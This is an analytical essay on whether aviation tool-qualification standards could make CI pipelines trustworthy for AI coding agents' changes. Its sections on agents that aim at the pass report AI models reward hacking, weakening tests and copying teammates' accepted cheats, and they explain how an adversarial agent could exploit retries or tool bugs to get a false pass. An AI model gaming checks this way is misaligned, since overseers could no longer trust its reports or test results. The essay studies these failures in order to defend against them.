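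When an agent can see test results and try again, a pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Suppose the agent reworks each of the 80 rejected changes. It gets half of them right, and the tests again catch 80% of those that are still faulty. Forty changes are now sound, 32 fail again and eight pass despite being faulty. The number of accepted faulty changes rises from 20 to 28, and with unlimited retries it would approach 33. Unlimited retries would also give the company about 67 more sound changes, so retrying may well be worthwhile.

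For this reason, Wu and colleagues want evaluators to separate the tests an agent could use while working from those held back for the final judgement.

### Audits of changes that passed

Most of the evidence on how often tests miss faults in agents' code comes from benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem from a real open-source project and checks its patch with tests written by the project's developers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that people screened for quality.

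In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the Verified tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. An AI model first wrote tests for the parts of the program that each fix affected. It then wrote incorrect patches that looked right and passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, dropping it to fifth place.

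One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepted only text. The original test used "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed that test but failed when Yu and colleagues tried a non-text password, such as a number.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited patches from newer models on five benchmarks, three of them built specifically to avoid weak tests. For each passing patch, an AI agent listed all the task's requirements, looked for gaps, and wrote a test for each suspected fault. A test counted only if the task's reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked that the task required the tested behaviour.

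The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, agents had to add support for assigning values to a list in reverse order. One patch overwrote the list while still reading from it. Assigning the list 10, 20, 30 to itself in reverse should give 30, 20, 10, but by the patch's logic it would give 10, 20, 10. The official tests missed the fault because they always copied from a separate list.

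Agents may also change more than the task requires. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly wrong were wrong because they made faulty extra changes in behaviour. It also found that vague problem descriptions had misled some agents. A test written from the same description might not reveal the resulting errors.

The results are probably less reliable when the benchmark has no hidden tests. *TensorBench* (2026) lets agents add their own tests. It used two AI judges to check 1,393 runs for signs of inflated results. In some runs, the agent had added irrelevant tests or weakened existing ones. The reported pass rates of 22.1% for Qwen3 and 31.7% for Gemini 3.1 are therefore only loose upper limits on the share of tasks those models completed.

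These audits have their own sources of error. AI models wrote most of the new tests, and a test can reject a good patch just because it differs from the reference solution. Both large audits tried to prevent this. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that depended on one particular solution, and Yao and colleagues set aside faults they blamed on an unclear task. But even the stronger tests miss some faults. Wu and colleagues advise against combining such rates, because each study starts from a different set of patches.

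The audits measure the share of accepted changes that are wrong. In the example, that share is only about 2% (20 of 920), although the tests missed 20% of the faulty changes. If the audits' 19.78% rate applied to the company, about 182 of its 920 accepted changes would be wrong, and fixing the runner would matter even less.

The company's real rate could be much lower, because benchmark tests often focus on a single fix, while a large company may have millions of tests. But most of those tests check existing features, and a new feature needs new tests.

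A company could estimate its own rate by borrowing a technique from Yu and colleagues. Someone could plant realistic faults in the payments code, such as a fee rounded in the wrong direction, and count how many the company's tests catch. If the tests caught 160 of 200 faults, the company would have some evidence for the 80% in the example, at least for the kinds of fault that person thought of. The company could also keep using the deliberately broken changes described earlier, which mainly test the pipeline's machinery.

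### Whether maintainers would merge the changes

Tests may also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, which came from five models and covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

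METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection partly reflects a reviewer's taste. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of those changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can normally respond to comments. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR thought better prompting could probably solve many of the remaining problems, so current agents may well do better.

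This is the most direct evidence available on what a company loses when it drops code review because the tests pass. Qualifying the test runner, even to TQL-4, would not have changed any of the maintainers' decisions. Better tests would catch some of the broken features. The company would still need other checks for code that works but is hard to maintain.

### Agents that aim at the pass

The faulty changes described so far were mistakes, but an agent can also pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating.

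Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. The AI security company ran each model through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and averaged the share of runs in which the model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

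The exact figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. The scenarios go beyond coding, so a company can't assume its own agents would cheat at the same rates. Still, this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

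In the 1,000-change example, if agents faked a pass on only 1% of the changes, the company would accept ten more faulty ones, 125 times as many as it would accept because of the runner's own errors.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade gaming the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

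| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team told that passing code is accepted, with no earlier work to read | 33% |
| Same team set-up, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| Same team set-up, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

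Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated themselves. Early warnings from honest agents worked better. In the large networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents had posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents had stayed silent.

The rates would probably be lower in everyday work, because Vaid took the problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which an agent can pass only by cheating, and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

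The results are still a warning for companies whose agents share a code repository. The 1,000-change example treats each change as separate, but once a company merges a cheat, every agent that later reads the code can copy it. A wrong expected value in a test also blocks honest work and rewards cheating. DO-178C's review of test cases would remove some of these errors, and a company could give its agents a simple way to dispute a test.

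### When the author works against the check

DO-330 treats a tool's errors as accidental. None of the 14 objectives at TQL-5 requires the applicant to consider input designed to deceive the tool. Aviation covers deliberate interference in separate security standards such as DO-326A, which is about unauthorised electronic access to aircraft systems. A coding agent has permission to submit code, so it isn't an intruder in the usual sense.

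An agent can get around a check without intending to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" for models without necessarily implying deceptive intent. The early repair programs had no intentions, yet they exploited weak tests because they kept searching until something passed.

A tool's measured error rate is less meaningful when the code's author is adversarial. The llvm-cov bug that left a condition out of the MC/DC report required a combination of features that programmers would rarely write by accident. An author who benefited from the bug could write that combination every time. The public list of known bugs helps honest applicants avoid them, but it could also help such an author find them.

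Retrying has a similar effect on random errors. If a runner wrongly passes one failing run in 1,000 and the errors are independent, an agent that submits the same faulty change *n* times has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of getting a pass. That is 0.2% for two attempts, nearly 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A runner that seems reliable enough for a human programmer may be unsafe for an agent with unlimited retries.

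The company would also need stronger separation between the pipeline and the code it tests. A test runner has to execute the agent's code, often on the same machine that records the results. DO-330's protection rules do not apply to a tool that needs only TQL-5, so a company could qualify an ordinary test runner without meeting them. Before relying on a pass, the company should submit code with the kinds of faults people introduce by accident and also have someone try to get a pass by cheating.

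Supporters of qualification can reply that aviation has the most important defences. Its independence rules stop authors from approving their own work, and its configuration controls stop them from quietly changing the tests. A software company could require both. The payments company's requirements already keep agents from changing the pipeline's settings or its list of required tests. If the company also protects the contents of existing tests, an agent can't pass by weakening them.

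The reply is convincing but incomplete, because agents may need hidden tests, which aviation's rules do not require. An avionics programmer can normally read the tests written by others. Vaid suggests that systems accept agents' work only after it passes hidden tests. These are hard to keep hidden because the agent learns something about them from every rejection. Wu and colleagues therefore count a final check as separate only if the agent sees neither the tests nor their results until it has chosen its final patch.

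Hiding tests also does little to catch honest mistakes unless the tests are good. SWE-bench already hides the tests it uses to judge patches, yet Yu and colleagues rejected almost a fifth of the patches that passed. Extra tests can reject valid solutions, although METR found this in only one of the 27 tasks it checked.

The main drawback of hidden tests is the time they take to write. Suppose an engineer spends half an hour writing them for each of the 1,000 changes, and they catch half of the 20 faults that the ordinary tests missed. That is 500 hours of work to stop ten faulty changes, or 50 hours each. This would be easy to justify for a fault in payout routing but hard to justify for one in a sales chart, so the company might reserve hidden tests for levels 1 and 2 of its scale.

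## Can a tool that keeps changing, or whose answers vary, be qualified?

The evidence for a qualified tool applies to one version of it in one environment. A software company may change some part of its pipeline several times a week, and after each change it has to ask whether the evidence still holds. Tools that use language models can also answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed anything.

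### One month of changes

An avionics company can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the same version of each tool until a project ends. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)*, for example, comes in editions for specific versions of the vendor's verification tools, so a company that has qualified one version has a good reason to keep it.

A CI pipeline is harder to freeze. GitHub updates the software on the machines it provides for pipelines about once a week. Rust's developers support each compiler version for only six weeks, as Gilcher notes in *Ferrocene* (2023). A payments company that stayed on old versions would also miss security fixes.

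DO-330's reuse rules, described earlier, distinguish between an unchanged tool, a changed environment and a changed tool. The table applies them to a hypothetical month at the payments company, assuming it merges agent-written changes at Stripe's rate.

| Change | Number in the month | DO-330 case | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operating system image on the pipeline's machines | 4 | Changed environment | Rerun the deliberately broken changes on the new image |
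| New version of the test runner | 1 | Changed tool | Analyse the change and rerun the affected broken changes |
| New version of a plug-in | 3 | Changed tool | The same |
| Edit to the pipeline's settings, such as a longer time limit | 5 | Changed tool, on a cautious reading | Decide which requirements the edit could affect and retest those |
| New version of a library in the product | 20 | Unchanged tool | None, unless the runner uses the same library |
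| Agent-written change to the product | About 5,600 | Unchanged tool | None |

Almost all the changes are to the product, and these don't affect the qualification, because the pipeline is meant to test new code. The other 13 changes each month are to the pipeline or its environment. If each took two hours to deal with, the company would spend 26 hours a month on them, or 39 eight-hour days a year. The earlier estimate was 40 days for qualification and upkeep together.

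The company could save time by installing routine updates together once a month. If it could analyse and retest each batch in six hours, the yearly total would fall to nine days, plus time for any urgent security fixes.

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much work it needs. In Zietsman's reading of DO-330, what matters is whether a change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the objectives it supports. An update could redesign all of a plug-in's reports without affecting the company's eight requirements. Another could make the plug-in repeat failed tests by default and keep only the last result, which would break the fourth requirement, even if the release notes described the change in a single line.

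Hosted CI services are a harder case, since the vendor can change its systems without telling customers. The company's pipeline will not run if a component differs from the version on record, but it can check only the components the company can see. Running the broken changes every night would reveal some of the vendor's hidden changes. To control the rest, the company would have to run the pipeline on its own machines.

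### How safety-critical teams use CI

Some safety-critical projects already test every change automatically. Fraunhofer IISB's *Software Verification*, part of the documentation for a battery-management system, describes a pipeline that tests every revision and rejects any branch with a failing test. Eclipse S-CORE's *Software Verification Plan*, from an open-source project for car software, similarly specifies that each automated build integrates the software anew.

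Avionics teams have a strong reason to adopt short, repeated development cycles. Umer compared two aerospace projects, one run in such cycles and the other in traditional sequential stages. The first used 76% less effort per requirement and had less than half the defect density, while meeting the Level A objectives. With only one project of each kind, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Verification took more work in the short cycles because the team had to repeat it each time, and Umer names continuous integration as one way to improve the process.

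A team can use CI without qualifying the pipeline by running the tests every day to find mistakes early, then repeating them at the end with qualified tools at recorded versions and submitting only the final results. Since the daily runs don't count as evidence, the pipeline can change as often as the team likes until the final run. The payments company can't copy this directly, because it releases software all day and has no final run.

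### Automating requalification

In *Qualification Material Available for GNATcheck and GNATcoverage* (2011), AdaCore announced the Qualifying Machine, a system that would keep a tool and its qualification evidence up to date together. AdaCore had taken only the first steps in developing it when it released qualification evidence for a coding-standard checker and a coverage tool. The company wanted to redo only the affected evidence after fixing a bug, so that each version of a tool would have its own accurate set. Its long-term aim was continuous certification, in which software would manage and check the links between requirements and tests. The announcement gave no figures for the time saved, and AdaCore's European president said the company was still solving the problem.

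The German company Ferrous Systems has since built something similar for Ferrocene, its version of the Rust compiler. According to the company's *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!*, the assessor TÜV SÜD has qualified the compiler for ASIL D under ISO 26262, SIL 3 under IEC 61508 and the strictest class of medical-device software. Ferrocene is not yet an example of DO-330 in use. Ferrous Systems says only that it supports customers working towards Level C under DO-178C, and the company was still looking for an aerospace partner when it published *Ferrocene 25.08.0*.

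Qualification took about three years. Gilcher and Bovensiepen (2023), in *Rust*, date the feasibility work to 2021, most of the writing to 2022 and the certificate to October 2023. The company needed a specification of the language, tests linked to each part of it, and evidence that its working methods would keep the requirements satisfied. Gilcher and Bovensiepen advise starting to link the tests early and doing a few hours at a time, because the work is repetitive and boring.

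Ferrous Systems imports the Rust project's latest changes every day, so it needs a process that can handle frequent change. Gilcher, the company's managing director, argues that ordinary CI is not enough. Suppose one programmer renames a function and another adds code that calls it by its old name. Each change passes its tests alone, but the program breaks once both are in the main copy. Ferrous Systems therefore uses a merge queue, a program that takes approved changes in turn, tests each one combined with the current main copy, and merges it only if the tests pass. The payments company should also use a merge queue, because its first requirement covers only the version proposed for merging, and another agent may have altered the main copy in the meantime.

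The pipeline also builds everything needed for a release each time it tests a change. Gilcher treats the qualification documents and the links between requirements and tests as part of the test suite, so a change that breaks them cannot merge. For example, the pipeline could reject a change that left part of the specification without a test. This keeps the evidence up to date with the product, which was also AdaCore's aim.

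Pietro explains in *How Ferrocene improves Rust* that Ferrous Systems wrote its own pipeline from scratch, with different compiler settings and operating system versions from the Rust project's. The new pipeline occasionally found problems that the original had missed, including a fault in the build system. Ferrous Systems' engineers also changed the test program to report an error whenever an instruction to ignore a test was invalid, which revealed tests that the Rust project had been skipping by accident. They also added a record of which steps and tests had run.

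The accidental skips provide direct evidence about a program that runs tests, which the compiler and coverage studies did not. Pietro considered the Rust project's pipeline thorough and had full confidence in its results, yet it had been reporting passes without running some of its tests. The payments company's second requirement, that a skipped test must count as a failure, would catch this kind of fault if the skipped tests were on the required list.

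Even so, Ferrous Systems has not automated the whole process. Florian writes in *Qualifying Rust without forking* that every build goes through the full qualification pipeline, but the company may not fully qualify every version because that still takes considerable human effort. Release 26.05.0 included changes from five versions of Rust. Daily testing and occasional qualification would also suit the payments company, but it would have to decide how much to trust a pass from a version it had tested but not yet qualified.

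A pipeline could probably repeat four of the 14 TQL-5 objectives automatically: installing the tool, testing it against its requirements, recording its version and archiving the results. People would still have to judge whether the requirements were right, read the list of known problems and carry out the independent reviews. Most of that work would be brief after a small update, but someone would have to confirm that the update was small.

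A language model might do some of the reading. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure and can run to hundreds of pages. The models found real weaknesses, but some of their comments were invented or too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

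Ferrous Systems also publishes an unusual amount of its evidence for Ferrocene. Anyone can read the compiler's documentation for the latest merged change, including its procedures, quality measures and test coverage. The FAA-funded researchers who wanted to study how vendors had developed their tools could not get such records. A company that bases its pipeline on open tools could ask for the same openness. The price need not be high, since Ferrous Systems charges €240 a year per user for the compiler.

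Cargo, the usual program for fetching Rust libraries and managing builds, is not qualified because a tool that uses the internet is hard to qualify, according to Ferrous Systems' training material, *Ferrocene*. The same version of cargo can produce a different result tomorrow if a file on a remote server has changed. The company suggests calling the qualified compiler from a simple script instead.

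Most CI pipelines download libraries on every run, so they have the same problem. The payments company could fetch its libraries in a separate step, compare each file with a recorded checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents), and then disconnect the test machine from the internet. A changed file would fail the comparison before it could affect a test result.

### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

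Even a frozen pipeline can give different results on two runs of the same code. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Its result may depend on the time of day, which of two operations finishes first, or a slow network. Google said in 2016 that about 1.5% of its test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree.

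Flaky tests do not prevent a company from qualifying its test runner. If a test fails at noon and passes at one o'clock, a runner that reports both results is working correctly. The problem is how the pipeline handles those results.

Suppose the payments company has 3,000 tests, and each fails once in 10,000 runs when nothing is wrong with the code. That rate is far lower than Google's, yet 26% of pipeline runs would contain at least one false failure. At 1,300 changes a week, the company's fourth requirement would mean somebody has to examine about 340 such runs a week. Many teams avoid this work by automatically rerunning any failed test and accepting a pass on the second attempt.

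Automatically repeating failed tests also lets some real faults through. Suppose an agent's change makes refunds go wrong whenever two requests arrive in a certain order, which happens in half of all test runs. If the pipeline ran the refund test only once, it would accept the change half the time. With one repeat allowed, it would accept the change 75% of the time, and with two repeats, 87.5%.

A better approach is to repeat the failed test many times and count the failures. If the fault appears in at least one run in ten, 100 repeats will almost certainly show it again. If the first failure was a one-in-10,000 accident, there is a 99% chance that all 100 repeats will pass. This also takes far fewer runs than repeating 3,000 tests.

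A qualified runner could then follow these rules:

- Record every result, and never replace a failure with a later pass.
- If any repeat fails, run the same test 100 times on the main copy without the change. Failures there suggest that the problem is older than the change.
- If all the repeats pass, mark the change "passed on repeat" instead of "passed". Let it merge at levels 3 and 4 of the payments scale, but have a person examine it at levels 1 and 2.
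- Remove a flaky test from the required list only with a named person's approval, and set a date for repairing it.

Levels 1 and 2 need the stricter treatment because a real fault that appears once in 10,000 runs looks exactly like a flaky test. In a payout system that handles a million payments a day, such a fault could affect about 100 of them.

### Why fixed tests suit language models badly

An AI reviewer's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the clock or the network. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may flag a fault on one run and miss it on the next. A company can reduce this variation by fixing the model's version and settings, but even a repeatable reviewer would be hard to test against fixed requirements.

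Engineers can learn a lot about an ordinary tool from a few well-chosen tests. If a coverage tool correctly handles one decision with three conditions joined by "and", it will probably handle others like it, because the same instructions process them all. The llvm-cov bugs show that this reasoning sometimes fails, but it still gives engineers a basis for choosing test cases. An AI reviewer might notice that one function pays a refund twice but miss the same fault in a function with a different name, and engineers have no design to consult that would explain the difference.

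The requirement is also hard to write. "The reviewer shall detect serious faults" is too vague to test, while a list of specific faults leaves out whatever its author did not think of. Zietsman quotes a study for EASA that describes the link between a neural network's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". A company could accept this and state the requirement as a rate, such as missing fewer than 1% of serious faults.

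An AI tool that writes tests is easier to deal with. It may produce different tests each time, but once the company saves one, that test runs the same way as any other. If a person compares the saved test with the requirement, that counts as verifying the tool's output, so the tool needs no qualification. The person still has to check the expected values independently, because the model may have misread the requirement.

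### What a statistical requirement would cost

To test the 1% requirement, an engineer could plant faults in otherwise sound changes and count how many the AI reviewer misses. If the reviewer's miss rate is *p*, and each fault is an independent trial, it will catch all of *n* faults with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1%, that probability falls below 5% at 299 faults. So if the reviewer catches all 299, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

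The table gives the number of faults for several limits and the time an engineer would need to prepare them, assuming half an hour each.

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted faults needed, with none missed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 hours |

Ruling out a 1% miss rate would take an engineer nearly four weeks, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 37 weeks. A good reviewer could also fail the test by bad luck, since one that misses one fault in 200 on average would catch all 299 only 22% of the time. The company could allow a single miss, but it would then need 473 faults to reach the same conclusion.

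Current AI reviewers would probably not pass. In the benchmark described earlier, the best one missed about 20% of the bugs that people had found before merging. But DO-330 compares a tool with the process it replaces, and participants in the earlier review experiment missed about half of the planted defects. To show with 95% confidence that an AI reviewer catches more than half, the company would need only 100 faults, and the reviewer would have to find at least 59 of them.

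The choice of limit therefore matters more than the sampling method. A company that replaces a light human review could measure its reviewers' miss rate on the same faults and set the limit near that rate. The test would then take about 50 hours to prepare. A company that wants the AI reviewer to be the last check on payout routing would need a limit closer to the one in the bottom row. In either case, the company must also give the AI reviewer sound changes and count the false alarms.

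All these figures assume that the faults are independent. An engineer who has to invent 299 faults might think of 30 and write about ten variations of each. If a reviewer that recognises one variation recognises them all, the test provides little more information than 30 faults would, and catching all 30 rules out only miss rates above about 9.5%. Similarly, running the reviewer ten times on the same fault measures how much its answers vary for that fault but adds no information about other faults.

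The planted faults must also resemble the ones that agents introduce. Suppose the engineer plants only coding slips, and the reviewer misses 0.5% of them. In real use, 20% of the agents' faults come from misunderstanding the request and the rest are coding slips. If the reviewer misses 40% of the misunderstandings, its overall miss rate is 8.4%, although it could easily have passed a test with a 1% limit. Using faults from the company's history would help, but that history contains only the faults that somebody noticed. Even a representative sample would be misleading if an agent searched for changes the reviewer accepts.

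When the vendor updates a language model, the qualification evidence has to be gathered again, because the update can change any of the model's answers and nobody can yet identify which ones will stay the same. An update to an ordinary tool, by contrast, may leave most of the evidence valid.

Restarting the count can take less work than the first round, because the company can reuse its 299 faults and running them takes only machine time. But if it edits the reviewer's prompt after each miss and reruns the same faults, it will gradually fit the prompt to them, and a perfect score will then be weak evidence that the reviewer can catch new ones. The company should keep some faults hidden from the engineers and replace them regularly.

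Frequent updates also increase the risk of accepting a poor reviewer by chance. If the vendor released twelve models in a year and each missed exactly 1% of faults, each would have about a 5% chance of catching all 299 and passing. The chance that at least one would pass is 46%. The company could use a stricter confidence level for each test, which would require more test faults, or skip some updates.

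### What regulators have published on AI

Aviation authorities' work on AI has mostly concerned AI that operates on board an aircraft or in ground systems, such as a program that recognises a runway in camera images. AI that helps engineers write or check ordinary software is different, because its mistakes reach the aircraft only if they get past the remaining checks.

EASA opened its first consultation on rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says it covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, including systems trained with or without labelled examples. The proposal sets out a general framework. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence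 consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) has also consulted on a new issue of its AI concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The paper extends the agency's technical guidance to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation where the human user may not be present.

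The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. By that distinction, an AI reviewer that uses a fixed version of a model is learned AI, and the vendor's next version is a new system that needs its own evidence.

EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards body, are still writing the main industry standard together, as far as they have announced. It will be published as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development and calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target date.

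The draft departs from DO-178C's approach in ways that could matter for tools. In Zietsman's account, developers would define the range of conditions in which the AI is meant to work, trace the model back to its training data, and show that its performance stays within statistical limits. A company could similarly state which programming languages, sizes of change and kinds of fault its AI reviewer handles, then draw its planted faults from that range. The sample would still not be perfectly representative, but an assessor would have a stated range to object to.

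EASA treats AI tools as a separate piece of work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" alongside the rulemaking and the concept paper in the agency's plan for 2024 to 2027. The agenda EASA (2025) issued for its AI conference that August included a workshop on the subject. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published a ruling on generative AI as a tool for developing or verifying airborne software.

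Without such a ruling, the ordinary rule in DO-178C also applies to AI tools. An avionics team can have a language model draft tests or comment on code today, as long as people verify the output or the team claims no credit for it. If the team wants to replace a human review with the model's, it has to qualify the model, and it would probably have to persuade the authority to accept statistical evidence in place of fixed tests.
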